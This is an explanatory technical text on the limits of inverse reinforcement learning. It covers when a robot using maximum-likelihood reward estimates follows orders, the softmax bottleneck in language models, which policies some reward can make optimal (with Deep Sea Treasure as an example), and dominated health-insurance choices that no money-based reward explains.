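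Milli and colleagues solve the problem by limiting the length of θ to *K*. If *K* is large enough, some permitted multiple of θ* makes the probability of the order greater than one half. The maximum-likelihood estimate fits the order at least as well, so the order's probability is also above one half under that estimate. No other action can be as probable, so the robot carries out the order. Together with the lemma on dominated orders, this shows that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate follows a first order exactly when the order is undominated. So if any IRL agent would follow a first order, this one does too.

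How large *K* has to be depends on the menu. With a noise rating of 1.4, the porch is barely a vertex. At θ = (−1, −2) it scores only 0.2 higher than its nearest rivals, and with β = 1 its probability passes one half only when these weights are about 3.5 times as large, which gives θ a length of about 7.8. If the designer had set *K* at 0.1, the estimate would point roughly in the direction (0.5, −0.7), the difference between the porch and the average of the four routes. The garden scores highest in that direction, so the robot would disobey an undominated order. The closer a vertex lies to the hull of the other actions, the larger *K* has to be, so no single limit works for every menu. Milli and colleagues recommend making *K* very large.

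The maximum a posteriori estimate and the posterior mean have no such guarantee, as the earlier robot with a strong prior on (−1, −1) shows. Milli and colleagues also state that a robot using the maximum a posteriori estimate can disobey a first order that the posterior-mean robot obeys. They omit the counterexample for lack of space, but one is easy to build with the original three routes. Suppose the robot gives (−1, −1) a prior probability of 75%, and (−1, −3) and (−1, −5) 12.5% each. After an order for the garden, with β = 1, these probabilities become about 43%, 25% and 32%. The most probable weighting is still (−1, −1), which favours the living room. But the mean is about (−1, −2.8), which favours the garden, because the two weightings that penalise noise heavily are together more probable than (−1, −1).

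Milli and colleagues count the guarantee in favor of the maximum-likelihood estimate, because an agent using it gives people the benefit of the doubt early on. They later use the guarantee to detect missing features. It applies only to the first order. By the tenth, the estimate must also fit the nine earlier orders, and if those were mostly sensible, the agent may disobey a mistaken tenth order.

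### What if the agent misjudges the noise?

The designer has to choose a value for β without knowing exactly how noisily a given person chooses. In Theorem 5, Milli and colleagues show that a wrong value does not change the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The proof relies on the choice probabilities depending on θ and β only through the ratio θ/β. Suppose the person's true β is 1 and the robot assumes it is 3. The best-fitting weights are then three times as large as they would be with the right β, and the ratio is the same. Multiplying every weight by three doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the robot's behavior doesn't change either.

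A prior breaks this symmetry because it fixes the scale of θ in advance. The robot with 80% of its prior on (−1, −1) goes through the living room if it believes β is 1. If it believes β is 0.25, it treats the order for the garden as strong evidence, since a person who chooses with so little noise would seldom order a route that wasn't the best. It then assigns 87% to (−1, −3) and goes through the garden. A robot that overestimates β gives the human's orders too little weight, and one that underestimates β gives them too much. A wrong β therefore does more harm to the posterior mean than to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

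Theorem 4 needs a limit on the length of θ, which conflicts with the rescaling argument in Theorem 5, where the robot can make θ arbitrarily long. If the porch has a noise rating of 1.4 and *K* = 10, a robot that believes β is 1 follows a first order for the porch. A robot that believes β is 100 would need weights a hundred times as large to fit the order equally well. The limit rules those weights out, so this robot ends up in the garden. The conflict should matter less after many orders, because a noisy human will eventually give orders that no single θ can explain perfectly. A finite best estimate then exists, and a large enough limit no longer affects it.

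Milli and colleagues suggest that Theorem 5 may help explain why maximum entropy IRL works well in practice even though it fixes β at 1. They restrict the suggestion to simple environments where noisy rationality is a reasonable model of people, and say elsewhere that humans are not truly noisily rational. The theorem also concerns a single β for every decision. Someone who chooses carefully on some errands and carelessly on others has no single β, and a robot that assumes one will give the careless orders too much weight, which rescaling θ cannot correct.

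### The same limit in language models

A language model computes the probability of its next token with the same formula as the noisily rational human with β = 1, using the token's stored vector in place of φ(*a*). Language model researchers have therefore encountered the same limit and measured how often it matters.

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved that a word whose vector lies inside the convex hull can never be more probable than every word on the hull. In the paper's example, "America" is almost certain after "the United States of", but if its vector lay inside the hull, the model could not give it a high probability in any context. The geometric-mean argument shows that, without further help, an interior word's probability always stays below one half.

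Demeter and colleagues measured this effect by training small models of two designs, with vectors of 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. They recorded the highest probability each word reached on the training text, then averaged the top 500 values separately for words classed as interior and words classed as outside the interior. In the simpler design at 100 dimensions, the average was 0.018% for interior words and 89.2% for the others. A trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences and has no such geometric limit, averaged 15.6% on the interior words.

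The gap narrowed as the number of dimensions grew. In the stronger design, which averages the predictions of several output layers, the figure for interior words rose from 0.4% at 50 dimensions to 40.0% at 200. The 40% figure is suspiciously high because averaging predictions does not lift the cap, so it could be true only if most of these words were mixtures in which one other word has nearly all the weight. A bias term, which adds a constant to each word's score, can raise a word above the cap, but Demeter and colleagues found that the biases were small on average.

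More likely, some of the words were not interior. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate test and tuned it to classify at least 1,000 words as interior in every model. The number of interior words they report therefore depends partly on the method.

Grivas and colleagues used an exact test that also accounts for bias terms. They found unreachable tokens in 13 of 150 models, all from a single collection of 32 translation models. GPT-2, BERT and the other language models had none. Only two of the unreachable tokens were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and the Russian for "preliminary" without its ending, and in both cases the model could spell the word with other tokens. Most of the rest were single characters. In a layer of 10,000 tokens with random weights, they expected no unreachable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions,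 and the models they tested had at least 256.

These results apply to a model that always outputs its most probable token. A model that samples from its probabilities can occasionally produce an interior token, just as a human who chooses noisily can order the porch.

Two forum posts link the limit to "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of several odd tokens that GPT models seemed unable to repeat. *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* conjectures that such tokens lie inside the hull. *a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens* reports that some do, and that others are reachable only when the model's computed vector points slightly away from the token's own. The posts are weaker evidence than the exact test, which found that every GPT-2 token is reachable.

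More recent work also suggests that the limit matters little for the tokens a model is most likely to need. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even an output layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, and support this with tests on trained layers. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough for a model to put the right token first, however large the vocabulary. This is possible because any number of points can lie on a circle, where each is a vertex of the polygon they form.

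Training may not find such an arrangement. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. The model learned the pattern easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though weights that solve the task exist.

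## Which policies can be made optimal when actions have later effects?

So far, the value of an action has not depended on what happens afterwards. When an action changes what the robot can do next, the agent has to compare whole policies, and it can reproduce only those that some reward function makes optimal.

The standard model for actions with later effects is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the robot reached its current state.

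Suppose the household robot stands at a junction with a jug of water. It can go left to the kitchen, go right to the study, or toss a coin to decide between the two rooms. It then stays in the room it reaches, so it has a choice only at the junction. The three states are the junction, the kitchen and the study, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise every reward function under which a given policy π is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, their condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains for a general audience, is

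(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action *a*.

- R is a list with one reward for each state.
- P_π is a table of probabilities. The entry in row *s* and column *s*′ is the chance of moving from *s* to *s*′ when the robot follows π.
- P_a is the same table for a robot that takes action *a*.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- The left-hand side works out to a list with one number per state, and "≥ 0" means that none of them is negative.

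To derive this condition, let V be the list of the policy's values, where each value is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from a given state onwards. The robot collects today's reward and continues from the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. If the robot takes action *a* once and then returns to π, it gets R + γP_aV instead. The policy is optimal if no such one-step departure increases the expected reward, so γ(P_π − P_a)V must have no negative entries for any action *a*. Dividing by γ gives the condition.

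Longer departures need no separate check. The fifth step of a five-step departure is itself a one-step departure, which gains nothing, so the robot does at least as well by returning to π after four steps. The same reasoning applies to the fourth step, and so on back to the first.

For the policy "go left", the kitchen and the study are each worth 10 times their reward, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Comparing left with right gives V(kitchen) − V(study) ≥ 0, and comparing left with the coin requires half that difference to be at least 0. So the condition is that the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the study's.

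R = 0 satisfies the condition for every policy, because both sides are then zero. Any reward that is the same in every state also satisfies it, because every policy then collects the same total. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives a version of the condition for rewards that also depend on the action, and R = 0 satisfies that version too.

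A modified version of the linear program for single orders tests whether a policy can be *uniquely* best. It replaces the zero on the right-hand side with a margin *t*, keeps every reward between −1 and 1, leaves out states where the robot has no choice, and maximises *t*. The policy can be uniquely best if the largest *t* is positive. Choi and Kim maximise the sum of the margins instead of the smallest one, because the smallest can fail to guide the search when several policies are optimal. Their method is a sensible way to select a reward, but it doesn't test uniqueness, because the sum can be positive even when one margin is zero.

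### Policies as points

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry behind the condition. It is mainly about learning from people whose behaviour falls short of optimal by at most a declared amount, but it begins with a single optimal demonstrator.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the share of discounted time the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

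*d*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over all steps *t* at which the robot is in *s* and takes *a*.

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. At the junction, the three policies that do not randomise have these occupancy measures:

| Policy | Junction, left | Junction, right | Junction, coin | Kitchen | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
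| Toss the coin | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one equation for each state. The time spent in the state must equal 1 − γ times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the flow into it from all states. These equations are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, which generalizes a polygon to any number of dimensions. For the robot at the junction, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the occupancy measures of the three policies in the table.

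A policy's expected total reward is the dot product of the reward list *r* and its occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. Policies have therefore taken the place of actions on a menu, with occupancy measures as their feature vectors and *r* as the weights θ. The rewards that make a policy optimal are those for which

*r*·(*d*_π − *d*) ≥ 0 for every point *d* of the polytope.

This set is the normal cone at *d*_π. It contains every direction in which no point of the polytope lies further out than *d*_π. As with a single menu, only a corner can be uniquely best, and a point in the relative interior is best only if all policies tie.

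For the coin, the cone has two conditions, one for each of the other corners:

- against left: 0.1(*r*_coin − *r*_left) + 0.45(*r*_study − *r*_kitchen) ≥ 0
- against right: 0.1(*r*_coin − *r*_right) + 0.45(*r*_kitchen − *r*_study) ≥ 0

Kim and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards that sum to one, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward. The constant reward is still allowed, and they give it as an example of a degenerate solution that cannot distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from any other.

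### Three reward classes

A reward on state-action pairs can make any policy that does not randomise uniquely optimal. The robot receives 1 when it takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Following the policy therefore earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and each departure lowers that total. At the junction, *r*_coin is 1 and *r*_left and *r*_right are 0, so the coin is better than both alternatives.

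*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, describes a similar construction but allows any positive payment for the prescribed action. The construction can fail if the payments differ between states. Suppose the policy is to stay put in each of two rooms, and staying pays 1 in the first room and 100 in the second. With γ = 0.9, always staying in the first room is worth 10, while moving to the second room for no payment and then staying there is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the policy is not optimal.

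This construction gives an IRL agent no advantage over one that copies the person's choices. The reward is only the policy written as a table of ones and zeros, so if someone rebuilds the house so that the left-hand door opens onto a staircase, the agent will still go left. The construction also covers only rules that depend on the current state. Someone who sends the robot left and right on alternate days follows such a rule only if the state records which way the robot went the day before.

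A reward that depends only on the state cannot make the coin strictly best. Left, right and the coin all earn the same reward at the junction, so the two conditions above become *r*_study ≥ *r*_kitchen and *r*_kitchen ≥ *r*_study. The coin is therefore optimal only if the rooms have equal rewards, and then all three actions tie.

The general rule follows from the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, which is

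R(*s*) + γ Σ P(*s*′|*s*, *a*)V(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This value is linear in the probabilities of the next states, so the argument about mixtures on a menu applies again: an action whose next-state probabilities are a mixture of those of the other actions can never be strictly best. A reward that depends on both the state the robot leaves and the state it enters has the same limit, because averaging it over next states is also linear.

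A person might well want the coin tossed, for instance because two thirsty people are waiting and a coin toss is fair to both. The designer could allow for this by splitting each room into two states, one for arriving after a toss and one for arriving without one. Tossing the coin would then lead to states that no mixture of left and right can reach.

A policy can fail even if each of its actions passes this test. Suppose both rooms are also reachable from the stairs, and a person sends the robot to the kitchen from the junction but to the study from the stairs. The choice at the junction is strictly best only if V(kitchen) > V(study), and the choice at the stairs only if V(study) > V(kitchen), so they can't both be strictly best. The person may prefer short walks, but a reward that depends only on states can't account for the length of a walk.

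Alexander Turner and colleagues use the same strict standard in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They record the discounted time a policy spends in each state, not its actions, and call this its visit distribution. A visit distribution is "non-dominated" if some reward on states makes it strictly better than every other. Going left and going right both have non-dominated visit distributions. Flipping a coin between them does not, because its visit distribution is the midpoint of theirs and so can't be strictly better than both.

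A linear reward in a few features is more limited still. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward of a state as θ·φ(*s*), which turns Ng and Russell's condition into a set of inequalities on θ:

θ·(μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *a*)) ≥ 0 for every state *s* and action *a*.

Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the vector of feature expectations for a robot that takes *a* in *s* and follows π from then on. Each inequality rules out half the space of weights, and the rewards that make π optimal are those whose weights satisfy every inequality.

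Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six white or grey cells, with the goal in one corner. The policy heads for the goal but detours around the grey cell. The inequalities imply that both colours have negative weights, and that grey is bad enough to justify the detour from the top right cell. A single demonstrated path that starts elsewhere shows only that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, so the two weights could be equal.

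Assuming a linear reward is not restrictive if the designer is free to add features, since the features can be nonlinear functions of the state. With one feature for every state, a linear reward can represent any reward on states. But when the list of features is fixed and short, a policy can be uniquely best only if its feature expectations lie outside the convex hull of those of the other policies.

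To compare the classes, add a dining room to the junction and describe each room only by its distance from the front door.

| Choice at the junction | Uniquely best under a state-action reward? | Under a reward on states? | Under a linear reward in distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 4 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dining room, 6 m | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study, 10 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coin between kitchen and study, 7 m on average | Yes | No | No |

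Each restriction on the reward projects the polytope onto fewer dimensions. A corner of the polytope may then fall inside the boundary of the projection, and the agent can no longer single out the policy at that corner.

### Ten treasures

Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem from multi-objective reinforcement learning, shows how many policies a short list of features can exclude. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 2011 paper by Vamplew and colleagues. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell at a time. Each step takes one unit of time, and the trip ends when it reaches one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are farther away.

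The table pairs the original treasure values, as listed in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with the length of the shortest route to each treasure. The last column gives the average treasure collected by a submarine that goes sometimes to the nearest treasure and sometimes to the farthest, in proportions that make its average number of steps equal to that length.

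| Treasure | Steps | Average treasure from mixing nearest and farthest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

No treasure is Pareto-dominated by another, since every longer trip brings back a larger treasure. But the eight middle treasures are all much smaller than the mixture values in the last column.

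Suppose the reward is linear and there is no discounting. Let *p* be the number of treasure points deducted for each step. The nearest treasure is then worth 1 − *p* and the farthest 124 − 19*p*. These are equal when *p* = 123/18, or about 6.83. The farthest treasure is best when *p* is lower, and the nearest is best when *p* is higher. At that value, all the other treasures are worse than these two, with the treasure of 2 trailing by 12.7 points and the treasure of 50 by 39.8. So an agent that values treasure and penalises time can only choose the treasure of 1 or the treasure of 124.

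A captain with fuel for 15 steps would still want the treasure worth 50, the best one within reach. The mixture that dominates this choice averages 14 steps, but 72% of its trips take 19 steps, and the submarine would run out of fuel on those trips.

Cassimon and colleagues describe a distinction that explains the disagreement. One can average the totals over many trips and then judge the average, or judge each trip separately and then average the judgements. The two procedures give the same answer when the reward is linear, so the agent cannot represent the captain's concern with each single trip.

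A nonlinear score can favour the treasure of 50. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, test one called Chebyshev scalarisation. It measures how far an option falls short of an ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and takes the largest result as the score, so lower is better. If the ideal is 124 points in one step and each extra step counts for 6 points, the treasure of 50 falls short by 74 points and 13 steps. The steps count for 78, so its score is 78. The next best option is the treasure of 74, whose 16 extra steps give it a score of 96. But the score depends on the totals for the whole trip and can't be split into a reward for each step, so methods guaranteed to find the best policy for an ordinary reward lose that guarantee.

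Discounting at the rate Shah and Jeewa used does not make the middle treasures optimal under any linear weighting. They trained a standard learner with 11 linear weightings at γ = 0.9, in 10 trials, and it found only the nearest and farthest treasures. At that rate, the treasure of 50 has a discounted value of 12.7, while a mixture of the two extremes with the same discounted time penalty yields 16.5. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise reports that only two policies can be optimal under a linear weighting. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) presents a method that recovers all ten treasures, whereas one baseline in the same experiment finds only the two extremes.

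The result depends on the treasure values and the map. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* redrew the map so that, at γ = 0.95, each treasure is best for about 10% of weightings. Other researchers changed the values so that they rise from 0.7 for the nearest treasure to 23.7 for the farthest, and each extra step generally adds less than the one before. According to *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, linear methods can in principle find all of these treasures. Without discounting, the one exception is the treasure of 20.3 at 14 steps. It lies exactly on the line between 19.6 at 13 steps and 22.4 at 17, so it can tie for best but is never the only best one.

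### Policies that randomise

Suppose a company sends out many submarines and has enough fuel for an average of 14 steps per trip. It does best to send 72% of them to the farthest treasure and 28% to the nearest. This policy is stochastic, meaning it chooses at random with fixed probabilities, and no ordinary reward can make it the only optimal policy.

Cao and colleagues cite the standard result that some optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it never randomises. The occupancy measure of a policy that randomises is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so at least one of those deterministic policies collects at least as much reward. A policy that randomises in a state it visits can be optimal only if all the actions it mixes there tie for best.

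With a penalty of 6.83 points per step, the company's policy is optimal, but so is any other mixture of the two trips, including always going to the farthest treasure. The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties. Brown and Niekum assume that a stochastic optimal policy gives every optimal action the same probability. An agent with this rule would send half the submarines to each treasure, for an average of 10 steps and 62.5 points.

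Ties also cause trouble for algorithms that learn from such behaviour. Two actions in the same state are both optimal only if θ satisfies an equation, and the weightings that satisfy it form a slice with no volume. Brown and Niekum point out that an earlier teaching algorithm, which measured the learner's remaining uncertainty by volume, would stop at the first pair of tied actions, even if the learner still had a slice of weightings to choose from.

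Suppose a robot at a junction can go left, go right, or toss a coin to decide between them. If it picks left or right with equal probability, it spends the same time in each room as if it had tossed the coin, but the two policies have different state-action occupancy measures. The first policy's measure is halfway between those of "go left" and "go right", while the coin policy's is a corner of the set of possible measures. A state-action reward can make the coin toss uniquely optimal because the designer listed it as an action. Without that action, the agent could reproduce the same behaviour only if going left and going right were both optimal.

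### A bonus for randomness

The set of policies that can be made optimal changes if the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. At each step, the bonus is β times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in the current state.

Cao and colleagues show that the best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows, including later bonuses. This is the formula for the noisily rational human with Q in place of θ·φ(*a*), but here the probabilities are optimal instead of reflecting a person's mistakes.

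Their first theorem starts from any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. The reward

*f*(*s*, *a*) = β ln π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ P(*s*′|*s*, *a*)*v*(*s*′)

then makes π the best policy, and *v*(*s*) is its value in state *s*.

At each step, the robot gains *v* of its current state and loses γ times *v* of the next state. One step later it gains *v* of that next state, discounted by γ, so the two terms cancel. Only *v* of the starting state remains, and it is the same for all policies. Each step also contributes β times the average of ln π(*a*|*s*) plus β times the entropy of the probabilities the robot uses. By Gibbs' inequality, the sum of these two terms is at most zero, and it is zero only if those probabilities are exactly π.

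Suppose the submarine company has only two options at the start of each trip, the farthest treasure and the nearest. With β = 1 and *v* = 0, the reward is ln 0.722 = −0.33 for setting out for the farthest and ln 0.278 = −1.28 for setting out for the nearest.

| Share of trips to the farthest treasure | Average reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.80 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| 72% | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
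| 100% | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The company's policy is now the only optimal policy. A policy that always takes the same action cannot be made exactly optimal, because the other actions have probability zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Very large reward differences can bring the agent arbitrarily close to such a policy.

The theorem requires that the reward can be set separately for each state and action. If the agent chooses once among the ten treasures and its reward is still linear, rising with treasure and falling with time, the bonus gives every treasure some probability, but the treasure of 50 can never have more than 36%. This limit comes from applying the earlier cap on dominated actions to the mixture of 72% and 28%.

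An agent that uses the bonus to explain a person's behaviour but drops it when acting can fail to choose the person's most common action. Suppose that from the front door a person goes to the workshop 60% of the time and to the study 40%. In the workshop they do one of ten things, each equally often. In the study they read 99% of the time. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and *v* = 0, going to the workshop is worth ln 0.6 + 0.9 × ln 0.1 = −2.58 without the bonus, while going to the study to read is worth ln 0.4 + 0.9 × ln 0.99 = −0.93. The agent therefore goes to the study.

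This cannot happen on a single menu, because the action with the highest estimated reward is also the most probable one. Here the model explains the visits to the workshop partly by the variety there, and an agent that ignores variety has no reason to go. Choosing a different *v* would not help, because it adds the same amount to every policy.

The choice of *v* matters when the agent moves to an environment with different transition probabilities, because the terms in *v* no longer cancel. Cao and colleagues prove that if the person is observed under two sufficiently different discount factors or sets of transition probabilities, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant.

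The second outcome is usual for an arbitrary pair of policies. With ten states and four actions, a state-action reward has 40 adjustable numbers. Matching one policy requires matching 30 independent probabilities, three per state, which leaves ten numbers free, one *v*(*s*) for each state. Matching two policies requires matching 60 probabilities, which 40 numbers can do only by coincidence. So a state-action reward can account for anything a person does in one house, as long as every action has some probability, but the same reward may fail when the person moves to another.

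## Do people make choices that no reward function explains?

The limits described so far matter in practice only if people make choices that no reward function explains. The best-documented candidates come from health insurance, where many employees pay extra for a plan that leaves them with less money.

### Paying more for a lower deductible

In the United States, employees usually choose a health plan from a menu their employer offers. They pay a yearly premium, plus their own medical bills up to an amount called the deductible. Above that amount, the insurer pays most or all of the cost. Plans with lower deductibles normally have higher premiums.

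In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor examined the health insurance choices of 23,894 employees at one American firm. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they divided medical costs between employee and insurer. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was financially dominated, meaning an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible would have cost the employee less.

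These two plans, with invented prices, have this property. The insurer pays everything above the deductible, and the table shows the employee's total cost for the year.

| Medical bills | $1,000 deductible, $1,000 premium | $500 deductible, $1,600 premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| $800 | $1,800 | $2,100 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,000 | $2,100 |

The plan with the lower deductible costs $600 more in premiums and can save at most $500 in bills, so an employee who chooses it loses at least $100 whatever happens.

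Taxes can change this. If the employee pays premiums from untaxed income and has a 30% tax rate, the extra $600 in premiums reduces take-home pay by only $420. Someone with bills of $1,000 or more would then save $80 by choosing the lower deductible, so neither plan would dominate the other. The number of dominated choices in a study can therefore depend on whether the researchers count costs before or after tax.

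Bhargava and colleagues found that most employees chose dominated plans, and that their excess spending equaled 24% of the premiums of the plans they chose. Beliefs about health can't explain such a choice. If each possible level of medical bills is a feature, and its value is the money the employee has left, then the employee's beliefs are the weights, as a player's beliefs were in the game theory result. The high-deductible plan is better on every feature, so it is better whatever the employee believes about their health. Fear of large bills doesn't explain the choice either, because an employee with large bills still has more money left under the high-deductible plan.

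Bhargava and colleagues ran experiments with hypothetical choices to find out why people chose these plans. The main reason seemed to be that people did not understand how insurance works. The size and complexity of the menu did not account for most of the dominated choices, and neither did an informed dislike of high deductibles.

### Is the firm an exception?

Many employers offer menus like this. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, used a survey of American employers that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan. They estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominated the other at roughly half of these firms, across a wide range of possible medical needs. An employee could typically expect to save more than $500 a year by choosing the high-deductible plan. They suggest that employers can create such menus unintentionally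 when they pass the large difference in the plans' average costs on to employees through premiums.

People also choose the more expensive plan from very short menus. Business Insurance's *Employment perk is common employment quandary* summarises an unpublished study by the economists Trevor Collier and Marlon Williams. The study looked at a Midwestern university that offered its employees two plans that differed only in cost. Of 2,300 employees, 97% would have been better off with the lower-premium plan, but 23% chose the other one, at an average cost of $2,000. This is weaker evidence than choices from a menu with strictly dominated plans, because about 70 employees would have been worse off with the lower-premium plan, and an employee who chose the other might reasonably have feared being one of them.

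The share was far higher at the large public university that Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024) studied in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*. Between 2014 and 2017, the university offered plans with high, medium and low coverage. It also paid money into a health savings account for employees who chose the low-coverage plan, $1,500 in 2015 for an employee and spouse. Applying that year's premiums, deductibles and cost-sharing rates, before tax and without fixed fees for visits, gives these yearly costs for a couple:

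| Medical bills | High-coverage plan | Low-coverage plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,904 | −$1,140 |
| $1,000 | $3,454 | −$140 |
| $4,000 | $3,754 | $2,860 |
| $10,000 | $4,354 | $4,060 |

Only 6% of employees chose the low-coverage plan. The rest paid an average of about $1,700 more per year than they would have under it.

At some high levels of spending, the low-coverage plan costs more than the others, although Leive and colleagues describe these cases as rare. Their main results therefore rely on second-order stochastic dominance. One plan dominates another if everyone who prefers more money to less and dislikes risk would choose it, given the probabilities of different medical bills. But an employee who cares only about keeping the year's costs below a certain amount might have a better chance of doing so with the high-coverage plan. The submarine captain with fuel for 15 steps had a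 similar goal.

Leive and colleagues also looked at whether the same employees made puzzling retirement saving choices. The university added 50 cents to each dollar an employee put into a voluntary account, up to a limit. Of the employees who chose the low-coverage health plan, 28% gave up this matching money by saving nothing, compared with 36% of those who chose a dominated plan. The difference was larger among employees aged between 59½ and 65, who could withdraw their savings without a tax penalty. In that age group, 18% of those in the low-coverage plan saved nothing, compared with 33% of those in a dominated plan.

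A taste for low deductibles would not by itself explain why the same people give up matching money. Poor understanding of benefits could explain both, and employees who knew a scheme's rules made better choices in it. A shortage of cash could also explain both. Employees who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency were more than twice as likely to choose a dominated plan and forgo the match. This association fell by half when Leive and colleagues controlled for knowledge of benefits and financial literacy, but it remained statistically significant.

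### What would an IRL agent infer from a plan?

Suppose an employee tells an IRL agent to enrol them in the plan with the $500 deductible in the first table. Whether the agent can do this depends on its features and on whether it allows their weights to be positive or negative.

Suppose each feature is the money left at one level of medical bills. If the weights must be non-negative, the employee's order is dominated, so the agent will choose the $1,000 deductible instead. If the weights can be negative, the agent can infer that the employee enjoys losing money and carry out the order. When a menu has only two options and their features differ, weights that can take either sign can always explain either choice.

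The agent might instead describe a plan by its premium and its deductible. A reward function that penalizes both can then explain the order, since an employee who dislikes a dollar of deductible more than 1.2 times as much as a dollar of premium will prefer the lower deductible. This preference makes little financial sense, because lowering the deductible by a dollar can never save more than a dollar. But the agent has no feature that connects deductibles to actual bills, so it will treat the ratio as a taste and keep buying low deductibles.

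A taste for low deductibles can't explain every choice, however. Consider a menu with three plans:

| Plan | Deductible | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Middle | $750 | $1,320 |
| Top | $500 | $1,600 |

Let *k* be the most, in dollars of premium, that the employee would pay to lower the deductible by one dollar. Choosing the middle plan over the basic one means paying $320 to lower the deductible by $250, so *k* must be above 1.28. Choosing it over the top plan means refusing to pay $280 more to lower the deductible by another $250, so *k* must be below 1.12. No value of *k* satisfies both conditions. An even mixture of the basic and top plans has the same average deductible as the middle plan and an average premium of only $1,300.

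The health-plan studies show that people make choices that no reward based only on money can explain, assuming that more money is better. They don't show that all reward functions fail. The survey by Leive and colleagues suggests that only some of these choices are errors. When the researchers replaced a complicated hypothetical menu with a bar chart of costs, the probability of choosing a dominated plan fell by 17%. But many people stayed with the dominated plan even with the chart, and they were more willing to pay a higher premium to avoid thinking about payment every time they needed care. An agent given only the enrolment form can't distinguish employees who misunderstood the menu from those who had such a preference.

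### One reward for several choices

So far, the agent has needed a reward function that explains one choice. A fixed reward function also has to explain the person's other choices, and sometimes no single function can explain them all, even when each choice is easy to explain separately.

Suppose the household robot receives an order on each of three days, and each day's menu has two routes.

| Day | What the person chooses | Chosen minus rejected (minutes, noise) |
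|---|---|---|
| Monday | Two minutes longer, one unit quieter | (2, −1) |
| Tuesday | Three minutes shorter, two units louder | (−3, 2) |
| Wednesday | Equally long, one unit quieter | (0, −1) |

A weighting θ explains a choice if its dot product with the difference vector in the last column is positive. On Monday, the person accepts two extra minutes to avoid one unit of noise, so if both weights are negative, a unit of noise must count more than twice as much as a minute. On Tuesday, the person accepts two extra units of noise to save three minutes, so a unit of noise must count less than 1.5 times as much as a minute. These conditions contradict each other.

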